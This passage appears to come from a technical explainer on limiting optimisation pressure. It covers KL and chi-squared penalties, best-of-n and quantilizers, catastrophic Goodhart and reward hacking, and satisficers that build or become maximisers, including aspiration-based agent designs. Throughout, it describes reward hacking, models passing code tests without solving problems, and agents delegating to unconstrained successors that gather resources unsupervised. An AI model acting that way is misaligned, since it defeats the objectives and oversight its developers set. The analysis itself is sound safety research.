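They concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. A model that switches from British to American spelling moves far from its base distribution in KL, though both scores may stay the same. A small change aimed at one kind of response can have serious effects while using very little KL. KL still works well as a scale within one method, because the same KL corresponds to the same kind of change.

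### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the average gain over the base model satisfies

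gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit comes from K. At 5.9 nats it is 3.4σ, which is quite tight, since picking the truly best of 1,000 responses gains about 3.2σ. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the others. This limit rises very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only about 40%.

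Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they chose the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that growth is slow for this proxy but doesn't establish which slow formula is right. When the labels had no noise, the evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies.

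The formula suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM) nats, but p is a theoretical quantity and nobody knows its value for a real model. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget would be 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 5.7 nats if p is 0.001.

The theory also explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. In the proof that the limit is achievable, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, and more pressure on such a proxy never lowers the average gold reward. The fall must come from proxies whose estimates are more certain than the data justify. More comparisons don't remove the limits on flawed objectives described for the railway agent, since each comparison conveys at most one bit about what people want. 300,000 comparisons therefore convey less than 40 kilobytes, and Marklund and colleagues expect a safe objective to need far more.

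### Stopping at the peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the hacking threshold as the pressure at which true reward peaks, and introduces an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find it. HedgeTune needs a sample of responses scored by both the proxy and a source of true reward, such as people or a more expensive reward model. It then calculates the setting at which slightly more pressure would no longer change the average true reward.

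It can tune soft best-of-n, among other methods, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The threshold is the λ at which true reward and proxy rank have zero covariance, the same condition as at the railway junction. In one test, where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the right λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more.

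The algorithm relies on a theorem that true reward either moves in one direction as pressure rises or changes direction exactly once. As stated, the theorem covers every bounded true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses with proxy ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then averages 0.61 for n = 3, 0.05 for n = 50 and 0.63 for n = 1,000. The average changes direction twice, so an algorithm that looks for a turning point could choose the worst n. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if true reward itself changes direction at most once across the ranks. That condition reasonably describes a proxy that fails only at the highest ranks.

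The threshold can also differ between prompts. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out that it may be impossible to know where best-of-n starts to do harm for a particular prompt. They instead calculate how much loss the proxy's errors can cause. Let ε be the proxy's typical error on base responses (the root of the average squared error). Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as probable, so the average squared error rises at most n-fold, and the average error is at most ε × √n. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error is at most 0.1 for n = 100. For n = 10,000 the limit is 1, the largest error possible on that scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow about this fast.

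Combining several models can also make selection more robust. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) take the probabilities from a base model and several reward models, raise each to an adjustable power, and multiply the results. Increasing the base model's power makes its unusual responses even rarer. They report that calibrating these powers made selection more robust to reward hacking without worsening its performance. As with HedgeTune, the protection depends on how well the calibration matches later use.

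### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers can train a policy to maximise the expected proxy score minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the base model. This is the workshop robot's objective with β = 1/λ, so the best policy again multiplies each response's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. According to *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, the penalty is meant to prevent overoptimisation and to keep the text fluent and varied.

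Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score the model reached at a given KL divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged. The penalty worked like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings, and they ran most of their other experiments without a penalty.

As with the film over the lens in the workshop, even a strict limit on KL is weak protection against a rare disaster. Suppose a disastrous response has a base probability of one in a billion and an optimised model gives it 1%, while keeping everything else in proportion. Then

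KL = 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

The response has become ten million times as probable, with a smaller KL than best-of-2 produces. A quantilizer with the same KL has 1/q = 1.16, so it gives the disaster a probability of at most 1.16 in a billion.

The difference is just as large at higher pressure. The table shows the highest probability the disaster can reach under three kinds of limit. Each column sets the limits to the values that one real procedure reaches. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 over the base distribution.

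| What we limit | Limits that fit a quantilizer with 1/q = 1.16 | Limits that fit best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1% | 31% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.0013% | 0.07% |
| Largest density ratio | 1.16 in a billion | 1 in a million |

These are worst cases. A model trained with a KL penalty makes a response more common only if the proxy scores it highly. For our disaster to reach 1%, the proxy would have to score it about 16β higher than ordinary responses, which is 1.6 points when β = 0.1. Whether a KL penalty works therefore depends on how large the proxy's errors become as responses become rarer.

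### Rare responses with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and distinguishes errors by their tails. An error is light-tailed if very large values become rare extremely fast, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than an exponential curve falls.

A response with base probability p has to score about β × ln(1/p) more than the rest before the optimised model produces it often. As p falls, this required score eventually rises faster than light-tailed errors, so extremely rare responses stay rare. Heavy-tailed errors rise faster than the required score, so at some level of rarity the penalty no longer prevents the model from producing such responses often.

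For example, suppose the error exceeds any large value x with probability 1/x². One response in 10¹⁸ is then overrated by at least a billion points. A model that gives such responses a total probability of one in a million gains about 1,000 points on average, with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. It otherwise behaves exactly like the base model, so people get almost nothing from the optimisation. Favouring responses with even larger errors gives a higher proxy score with even less KL divergence.

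Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the base model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy become as useful as we like. The independence assumption is strong, because a reward model's errors probably depend on what makes a response good, as in the example of length.

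They also searched for responses with extreme scores in existing reward models, and found that the tails of the scores were consistent with light-tailed errors. That is reassuring for those models, but other sources of reward, such as money earned or clicks, may have heavier tails. Developers can remove the tail by limiting the score to a fixed range, or by replacing it with the response's rank, as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* does. A KL penalty then does limit density ratios.

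The optimum can be hard to check even when rewards have light tails. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy's average score is 10 standard deviations above the base model's. The base model would write a response that good about once in 10²³ attempts. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* calculates that it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples to estimate the factor that rescales the probabilities. Training stops long before the optimum, but a proxy's accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on responses this rare.

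### A base model that isn't sure

The penalty also assumes that the base model would rarely do anything disastrous. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this assumption fails when the base model only predicts what a trusted person would do.

They consider an ideal predictor that takes a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses about the person. If a hypothesis has weight w, the average gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability the hypothesis gives it. An agent that behaves exactly as the hypothesis describes therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most ln(1/w) over the whole sequence, however long it is.

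Suppose the predictor has watched a painter for years, and one of its hypotheses is that the painter works normally until the workshop first gets a purple delivery van, then covers the camera in every later job. Nothing observed before a purple van arrives can count against this hypothesis, and an ideal predictor gives it more weight because it is short. If its weight is one in a million, the total penalty for covering the camera for ever is at most 13.8 nats. Over a million jobs, that is almost nothing per job, even though the real painter would never cover the camera. A capable agent could also meet the condition itself by ordering a purple van.

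Making the predictor more accurate on ordinary days doesn't remove the problem, because the uncertainty is about unprecedented situations. A density-ratio limit has the same weakness if we apply it to the predictor instead of the person. As a theoretical alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks for help when the hypotheses disagree.

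Their proof concerns ideal predictors and very capable agents. They also fine-tuned a language model under a KL limit and found behaviour that makes the argument plausible in practice, but they accept that current systems were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes.

### Squaring the ratio

The chi-squared divergence lies between KL and a strict density-ratio limit in the table above, because it squares the ratio instead of taking its logarithm. It also limits the effect of errors directly. If π is the optimised model and π₀ the base model, then for any error

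average error under π ≤ √(average of (π/π₀)² under π₀ × average squared error under π₀)

The first average is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Developers can measure the second by testing the proxy on ordinary responses. No similar inequality holds for KL, so heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues use this in a method called inference-time pessimism. It draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to (score − threshold)/β, or zero for scores below the threshold. A response's probability grows in proportion to its score above the threshold, rather than exponentially as with a KL penalty. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as probable as under the base model, compared with up to about 22,000 times for a KL penalty with the same β. Drawing more samples doesn't increase the pressure,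 because β sets it separately.

The researchers compared the method with best-of-8,192 on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics by 5.6%, and the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did better by less than a percentage point. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because they reported its results for the best β but did not tune n.

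Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) apply a chi-squared penalty during training, in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r under the base policy, and call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy makes the true reward worse than the base policy's. With gains measured in standard deviations, their guarantee is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

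The part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can't rise by more than the square root of the divergence. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation with a divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise.

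For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as which actions they choose there, because a small change in actions can lead to situations the base policy never reaches. They tested the penalty on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and on a language model trained with human feedback. It generally prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions. The guarantee still depends on a correlation measured in situations the base policy reaches, and the chi-squared limit would still allow a one-in-a-billion disaster to become thousands of times more likely.

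### What developers do

Research papers still describe a limit on divergence as normal, and in September 2026 Aouad and colleagues called it a consensus recipe. Training reports from 2025 are more divided on using one, especially for reasoning models, where the reward often comes from a program that checks answers to mathematics problems or tests code.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a KL penalty with a very small weight, 0.001. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty in *DAPO*, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) also removed it, partly because keeping a copy of the base model in memory uses computing power. Developers who don't publish their methods may do something different, but the penalty is clearly optional, and developers drop it when it limits performance.

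Dropping it is less risky if the reward is accurate, and a program that checks a sum makes fewer mistakes than a reward model. Tests on code are easier to exploit, since a model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem.

### Moving the anchor

Some developers keep the penalty but change the reference model during training. Every 400 steps, *DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) also reset the reference model periodically in *ProRL*, so that training could continue when the penalty had begun to hold it back. The reference model also changes whenever a developer trains a model in several stages and measures each stage's divergence from the previous one.

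KL limits don't add up across stages. Suppose each stage may move 0.15 nats from the one before, and every stage favours the same disastrous response with a base probability of one in a billion:

| After stage | Highest probability with a KL limit of 0.15 nats per stage | Highest probability with a density-ratio limit of 1.16 per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.2 in a billion |
| 2 | 10% | 1.4 in a billion |
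| 3 | 30% | 1.6 in a billion |
| 4 | 57% | 1.8 in a billion |
| 5 | 83% | 2.1 in a billion |

The five KL limits add up to about 0.76 nats, but the final model is nearly 17 nats from the original. If the developers had kept the original model as the reference and allowed 0.76 nats in total, the response's probability could have reached only 4.5%. Limits on density ratios multiply, as they did for the quantilizer's repeated choices, so developers who use them know the worst case.

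A fixed penalty has the same problem. If training reaches its optimum at every stage and the reward stays the same, each stage multiplies a response's probability by e^(score/β) again. Five stages with penalty β then give the same model as one stage with penalty β/5, though the developers may believe they have kept the penalty constant.

Moving the anchor can be useful if the reward model changes too. Gao and colleagues considered training in k rounds, where people judge the latest model's responses before each round and a new reward model learns from their judgments. If their curve for reinforcement learning holds in every round and the distances d add up, the final gold score is higher by b × d × ln k than after one long round. The new judgments correct the proxy's errors on the kind of response the model has started to write. They don't help with ordinary noise in the proxy, and Gao and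 colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds were too short.

Developers who move the anchor can keep a copy of the original model and calculate how much more probable each new response is than it was under that model. This would show gradual drift that doesn't show up in the stage-by-stage figures. It wouldn't establish a limit on the density ratio, because a response that the new model writes once in a million attempts will probably not appear in a sample of a few thousand.

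## An agent that builds another optimiser

When developers train a language model in stages, they decide what the next model will be like, but a capable agent might make that decision itself by rewriting its own code or building another AI to do its work. Limiting the original agent is of little use if its successor has no limit.

Suppose the car painter is a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing one pink car, and that it can write software. Spraying the car twice and checking the result has a 0.97 chance of success, so that plan passes. The painter could also write a maximiser with the same goal and let it paint the car. If the new program fails to run 1% of the time and otherwise almost always succeeds, this plan has about a 0.99 chance of success, so it passes too. Whether a plan passes depends only on the probability of one pink car, not on what else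 the maximiser might do to raise that probability.

The maximiser would fail the test only if the painter had more than about a 5% chance of making a fatal programming error. Building the maximiser therefore becomes an option as agents get better at writing software.

### Armstrong's argument

So far, the satisficer is merely allowed to write a maximiser. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that it also has a reason to become one. He starts from an inequality:

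E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

Here U is utility and E is expected value. The maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility. The satisficer sometimes takes a different one, so it can't do better on average. If a satisficer has a strategy that meets its threshold, it can therefore also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser choose the strategy. Armstrong adds that if the original strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the rewrite is easier. He concludes that we should expect satisficers to be as dangerous as maximisers, unless somebody programs exceptionally good rules against such rewrites.

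The inequality assumes that the two agents are equally capable and that nobody penalises an agent for being a maximiser. A reader suggested that a satisficer might prefer modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. But a maximiser could make modest demands too, if they gave it the best chance of success.

The step from "acceptable" to "easier" is weaker. A satisficer does not, by definition, prefer easy plans. It needs a further rule for choosing among acceptable plans, and Armstrong's argument works only if that rule favours simple ones. That is plausible for an agent that considers the simplest plans first and stops at the first acceptable one. For satisficers in general, the argument shows only that becoming a maximiser is nearly always acceptable, which is less than the title claims.

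Readers also asked why a satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold would change at all. Armstrong answered that the threshold applies to actions, and becoming a maximiser is an action that meets it. If remaining a satisficer were enough, the agent would do only that and never get anything done. Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold in future doesn't help, because once its expected utility was high enough, it could blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could lower its expectations.

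Another reply changed what the agent satisfices. With a target of nine expected paperclips, the agent can accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. A reader proposed counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome before taking the average, which makes this gamble almost worthless. But an agent that maximises this capped score is still a maximiser, and the cap doesn't make it mild. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that a satisficer on either definition is a maximiser or soon becomes one.

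### Sally and the second prize

If a satisficer needs a maximiser's decisions to reach its threshold, it could make those decisions without rewriting anything. A reader called BruceyB replied with a counterexample.

Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, he offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected result is therefore

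½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below the target. A maximiser would wait for the ten and get 9 on average. Before the coin toss, turning herself into a maximiser meets the target and staying as she is doesn't.

The example relies on Sally making each decision separately. An agent that chose a complete policy before the show would plan to refuse the nine and then follow that plan. It doesn't need to rewrite itself, though in this game it behaves exactly like a maximiser. When several policies meet the target, it can still use its original rule to choose among them.

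Sally could also do something less drastic and raise her target to ten. She would then refuse the nine and get 9 on average, just as a maximiser would. So the example shows that a satisficer may have to become more demanding, but not that it has to become a maximiser.

One commenter thought the real problem was that a satisficer might build a maximiser, rather than become one. Building a "minion" that gathers as many resources as it can is often a simple way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. The satisficer may then stop while the minion carries on unsupervised. Banning the satisficer from rewriting its own code wouldn't prevent this.

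### Consistency and stability

An agent is reflectively consistent if it can approve of a successor that decides the same way it does. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines a stricter property, in which an agent is stable in some respect if it would only ever build successors that think similarly in that respect. His example of an agent that is consistent but not stable is a satisficer, which will approve of another satisficer but may also approve of a maximiser. A dangerous agent can also be stable. An agent that only wants paperclips, for example, is stable in its goal because it only tries to build other agents that want paperclips.

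Armstrong's later post, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, argues that satisficers are inconsistent because in some situations they prefer to become maximisers. Sally is inconsistent in this way if a successor must have the same target to count as similar, but not if any satisficer counts, because she can approve of one with a target of ten.

Suppose that the car painter needs a success rate of at least 0.95, that it can rely only on the rate its successor's threshold guarantees, and that the new program fails to run 1% of the time. A successor with a threshold of 0.95 then guarantees only 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, so the painter has to give it a threshold of about 0.96. If every successor hands the task on in the same way, the fifth needs a threshold of 0.999. The fifth may therefore have to go to much greater lengths than the first, even though all of them are satisficers.

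An agent therefore has to preserve its degree of mildness as well as the kind of rule it uses, and Arbital describes this stability as a design goal.

### Counting what the successor does

Arbital describes reflective stability as the key subproblem of mild optimisation. It uses θ (theta) for the permitted degree of optimisation. Under its rule for successors, building a second AI could count as a θ-mild solution only if that AI is also θ-mild.

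Arbital applies the same principle to daemons, its term for optimisers that arise as a side effect inside the system or in its surroundings. Their optimisation should count against the limit even if producing them took no effort. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that any search through a large enough space of possibilities may produce an optimiser inside the agent, much as training can produce a mesa-optimiser. The workshop robot might also create optimisers outside itself by offering a bonus to whichever supplier gets the highest camera scores. Several companies would then be optimising the proxy on its behalf, even though it had written no software.

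The principle is reasonable, but it needs a measure, and the obvious candidates miss a lot. Measuring in bits gives the same result whether the robot paints one car pink or builds a successor that paints that car and a billion others, because the extra cars don't affect the score. Counting the successor's computing power would miss a successor designed to need little of it, and counting only search has the same problem.

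A limit on density ratios looks more suitable. Suppose we call an agent θ-mild if it is never more than θ = 100 times as likely to take a course of action as the people we trust are. If we compared each successor only with the agent that built it, the limits would multiply, reaching 10,000 for the first successor. The same thing happens when developers update the reference model during language-model training. We therefore have to compare every generation with the people we trust.

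Even then, the risk grows with the number of successors. With 10,000 successors, each as mild as the first agent, a sufficiently rare disaster can become almost a million times as likely as it is with one person. The limit would have to cover the successors' combined actions.

Checking such a limit in advance requires predicting what the successors will do, which is hard because an agent usually builds a successor that is better than it at something. Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection for the general problem of trusting a future self to use its intelligence for our goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The passenger in the friend's car can trust his friend to reach the destination without predicting the route, but he would need to know something about the route to tell whether the drive was mild.

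Proofs about successors have their own difficulties. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning concludes is logically inconsistent. If it instead trusts its future self without a reason, it may put off a task for ever because it always expects to do it later. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the positive results so far apply only to limited decision rules, such as satisficers with a threshold. These results concern whether the successor will reach the threshold, not whether it will go too far beyond it.

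Optimisers that arise by accident are even harder to account for, since the agent can't add up the effects of something it doesn't know about. Arbital expected progress on successors and daemons to come mainly from theoretical analysis of agents with unlimited computing power, because both seemed hard to produce in the machine learning systems of the time or to model faithfully in a toy problem.

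### Would a quantilizer stay a quantilizer?

Another approach is to limit how often the agent decides to build a successor, instead of counting what the successor does. The quantilizer's bound applies to delegation in this way, but sources disagree about how well it works. Arbital says that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer" or to build a more powerful optimiser. Demski and Garrabrant say quantilization probably doesn't preserve itself, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents.

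We can test both claims with a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of actions (q = 0.01). Suppose that writing a maximiser has the highest expected score. If the people in the base distribution write a maximiser in one job out of a million, that action makes up a ten-thousandth of the top group, so the quantilizer picks it once in 10,000 jobs. If they write one in 1 job out of 50, that action fills the top group, so the quantilizer writes a maximiser every time.

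| q | Probability of writing a maximiser if people do it once in a million jobs | Probability if people do it once in 50 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 1 in 20,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |

A satisficer has no such protection in either case, because its rule doesn't depend on how rare an action is. Arbital is therefore right about the first column. The last column supports Demski and Garrabrant, who also warn that designers can keep adjusting a quantilizer for better performance, with growing risk, until it fails, possibly quite suddenly.

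The right column depends on the job. Car painters hardly ever write maximisers, but Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is already improving itself or building other agents, so the relevant people are programmers doing the same. "Take the option with the highest score" is an ordinary line of code, so one in 50 may well be too low for those programmers.

Even in the favourable case, the quantilizer gives no weight to remaining a quantilizer. It leaves its software alone in 9,999 jobs out of 10,000 only because painters leave theirs alone. It would also hardly ever build another quantilizer. If people write one once in 10 million jobs, the agent will do so at most once in 100,000. It is not stable by Yudkowsky's definition, which requires that it never build anything other than a quantilizer.

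The small probability also adds up over repeated decisions, because a maximiser would not turn itself back into a quantilizer. An agent that makes one such decision a day, with a one in 10,000 chance of writing a maximiser each time, has a 63% chance of having written one after 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Quantilizing once over the whole period gives no better guarantee, because people would write a maximiser at some point in about 1% of such periods, which is enough to fill nearly the whole top group.

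Part of the disagreement comes from two versions of the quantilizer. The one in the table limits actions, while Arbital describes one that limits outcomes. This second agent compares outcomes with what would happen if it did nothing, then aims for a random outcome in the top 1%. For this agent, it doesn't matter how often programmers write maximisers. If a galaxy full of pink cars has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ when the agent does nothing, the agent may give it a probability of at most 10⁻²⁸, however it comes about. The agent would avoid building a maximiser that leads there because doing so would make that outcome too probable.

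This protection is stronger, but the agent must predict the outcomes of whatever it builds, which again raises the problem of predicting a more capable successor. Arbital also notes that if a good long-run future is very improbable when the agent does nothing, the agent would apparently choose policies that fall short of that future.

### A target with an upper end

A satisficer accepts a maximiser because it never counts a higher expected score against a plan. Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* therefore adds an upper bound, proposing a "doubly bounded satisficer" that tries to keep its expected utility between two numbers. This agent won't usually turn itself into a maximiser of that utility, because its expected utility would then exceed the upper bound.

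Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and must choose one of them as its utility. If the target is a narrow range around ½, choosing at random works. If the range is around ⅔, the agent has to take the larger number nearly every time, because ⅔ is the highest average anyone can get. In between, it could take the larger number when both are above ½ and otherwise choose at random, which doesn't correspond to maximising any natural utility function. (The post gives the average for this policy as 19/48, but it works out at 25/48.)

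An upper bound on the utility an agent aims for doesn't stop it from becoming a maximiser of something else. Armstrong notes that, when there is no uncertainty, the agent could turn itself into a maximiser whose utility is 1 if the original utility is in the target range and 0 otherwise. In an uncertain world, such a successor would have reason to keep checking and rechecking, to raise the probability that the original utility is in that range.

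### Aspiration-based agents

SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed this kind of target into working algorithms. Its overview, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), starts from the assumption that no AI should maximise any function of the state of the world. The designers instead give the agent an "aspiration", a value or range for the expected total of some quantity. The quantity could be the number of apples in a kitchen or the average temperature of the Earth, and more of it need not be better.

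Reaching a target on average is easy to do badly. An agent that has to bring the Earth's temperature back to its pre-industrial level could toss a suitably weighted coin and cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The average would be exactly right. The project's algorithm therefore looks for moderate actions at each step:

1. Before it starts, the agent works backwards from the end of the task and calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from every situation and after every action.
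2. For each action now available, it sets a target, which is the value within that action's range closest to its current target.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and another whose target is no lower.
4. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the current target.
5. When it sees what has happened, it gives itself a new target at the same relative position in the new range. If the old target was a quarter of the way up, so is the new one.

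*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* uses a shopping trip as an example, in which a robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three. If it walks, it always arrives in time, so it can expect between 3 and 6 apples. If it takes the bus, it arrives in time two times out of three, so it can expect between 2 and 4. If it stays at home, it gets none.

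The robot might pick walking and staying at home as its two actions. Their targets are 3 and 0, so it walks with a probability of 5/6 and then buys one pack, which gives 2.5 apples on average. It might instead pick the bus, whose range already includes 2.5. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the robot's new target if it reaches the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this target by buying two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise. The bus gets it to the market two thirds of the time, so the average is again 2.5 apples.

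Heitzig and his colleagues prove that the expected total equals the target if the agent's model predicts the probabilities of events correctly, the target is attainable at the start, and the task has a finite number of situations, none of which can recur. The proof works backwards from the last step. The random choice in step 4 and the rescaling in step 5 both keep the average where it should be. A similar theorem covers a target range instead of a single value. Both theorems concern only the average, so a single shopping trip can still end with six apples or none.

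Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. With two quantities, the algorithm finds three reference policies whose expected results form a triangle that contains an acceptable point, and in general it needs d + 1 policies for d quantities. At each step, the agent shifts the target set to fit within what an action can achieve, and shrinks it if necessary. It can choose any available action as one candidate, and mixes it with others that pull the average back towards the target.

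The paper's experiments tested the search for reference policies. In small random environments with two actions per step, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. This is evidence that the method can be fast, but the experiments didn't test whether the agents behave safely or what they would do if they could build other agents.

### Moderation is harder than it looks

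An agent with a target usually has many ways to reach it, and the project hopes to use that freedom to choose safe ones. Its overview illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Under a simple rule that keeps its targets away from the extremes of what is possible, the agent harvests the maximum of six apples on each of the first two days. Under another rule that keeps each day's harvest moderate, it does nothing for four days and has to hurry at the end. When the two rules are added together, it still harvests six apples on the first day. The rules fail mainly because they cover only one step at a time.

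Dima and colleagues discuss criteria that look further ahead. One of them, the disordering potential, is the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause from a given situation. They suggest avoiding situations where this is high, in case the agent fails or turns out to pursue disorder. They advise against strictly minimising any such criterion, and prefer that the agent choose actions at random, with safer actions more likely.

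### Can an aspiration-based agent delegate?

If the target range extends up to the highest attainable total, the agent begins as a satisficer. Dima and colleagues point out that its later targets may shrink away from the maximum, so it would avoid maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer. But later targets can't stop the agent from building a maximiser as its first action, because the maximiser's expected total is within the initial range.

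A range with a lower upper limit works better, because an apple maximiser that would collect a million apples overshoots a target of fourteen. But the agent could build it with a probability of 14 in a million and otherwise stay at home, which gives exactly fourteen apples on average. The algorithm allows this mixture if it picks those two actions. Constraining only the average therefore doesn't rule out a small chance of an extreme successor.

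The agent could also build a machine that maximises the probability of having exactly fourteen apples. Dima and colleagues suggest low variance as one criterion for choosing among actions, and such a machine would meet the target with almost no variation. The criterion would therefore favour the machine over a robot that goes shopping, even if the machine took over the orchard to make sure it had fourteen apples. The disordering potential might not help either, because if the machine kept everything under its control, the first agent could no longer cause much disorder and the situation would count as safe.

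*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* says in a footnote that the agent might "outsource" maximisation, and that a further rule against causing other agents to maximise is beyond the project's current scope. The project's researchers also require people to write the agent's decision algorithm by hand instead of letting it emerge from training. This makes an optimiser less likely to arise by accident in that algorithm, but it doesn't restrict what the agent builds.

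The same framework offers a way to delegate mildly. Dima and colleagues note that a complex system could divide its task into subtasks and pass each one down as a target set. If every subordinate agent used the same algorithm and had a correct model, each would meet its own target on average, and none would maximise. This would be a concrete version of Arbital's θ-mild successor. But the algorithm doesn't make an agent prefer such a subordinate to a maximiser that meets the same target, so the designers would have to prevent the agent from building any other kind.
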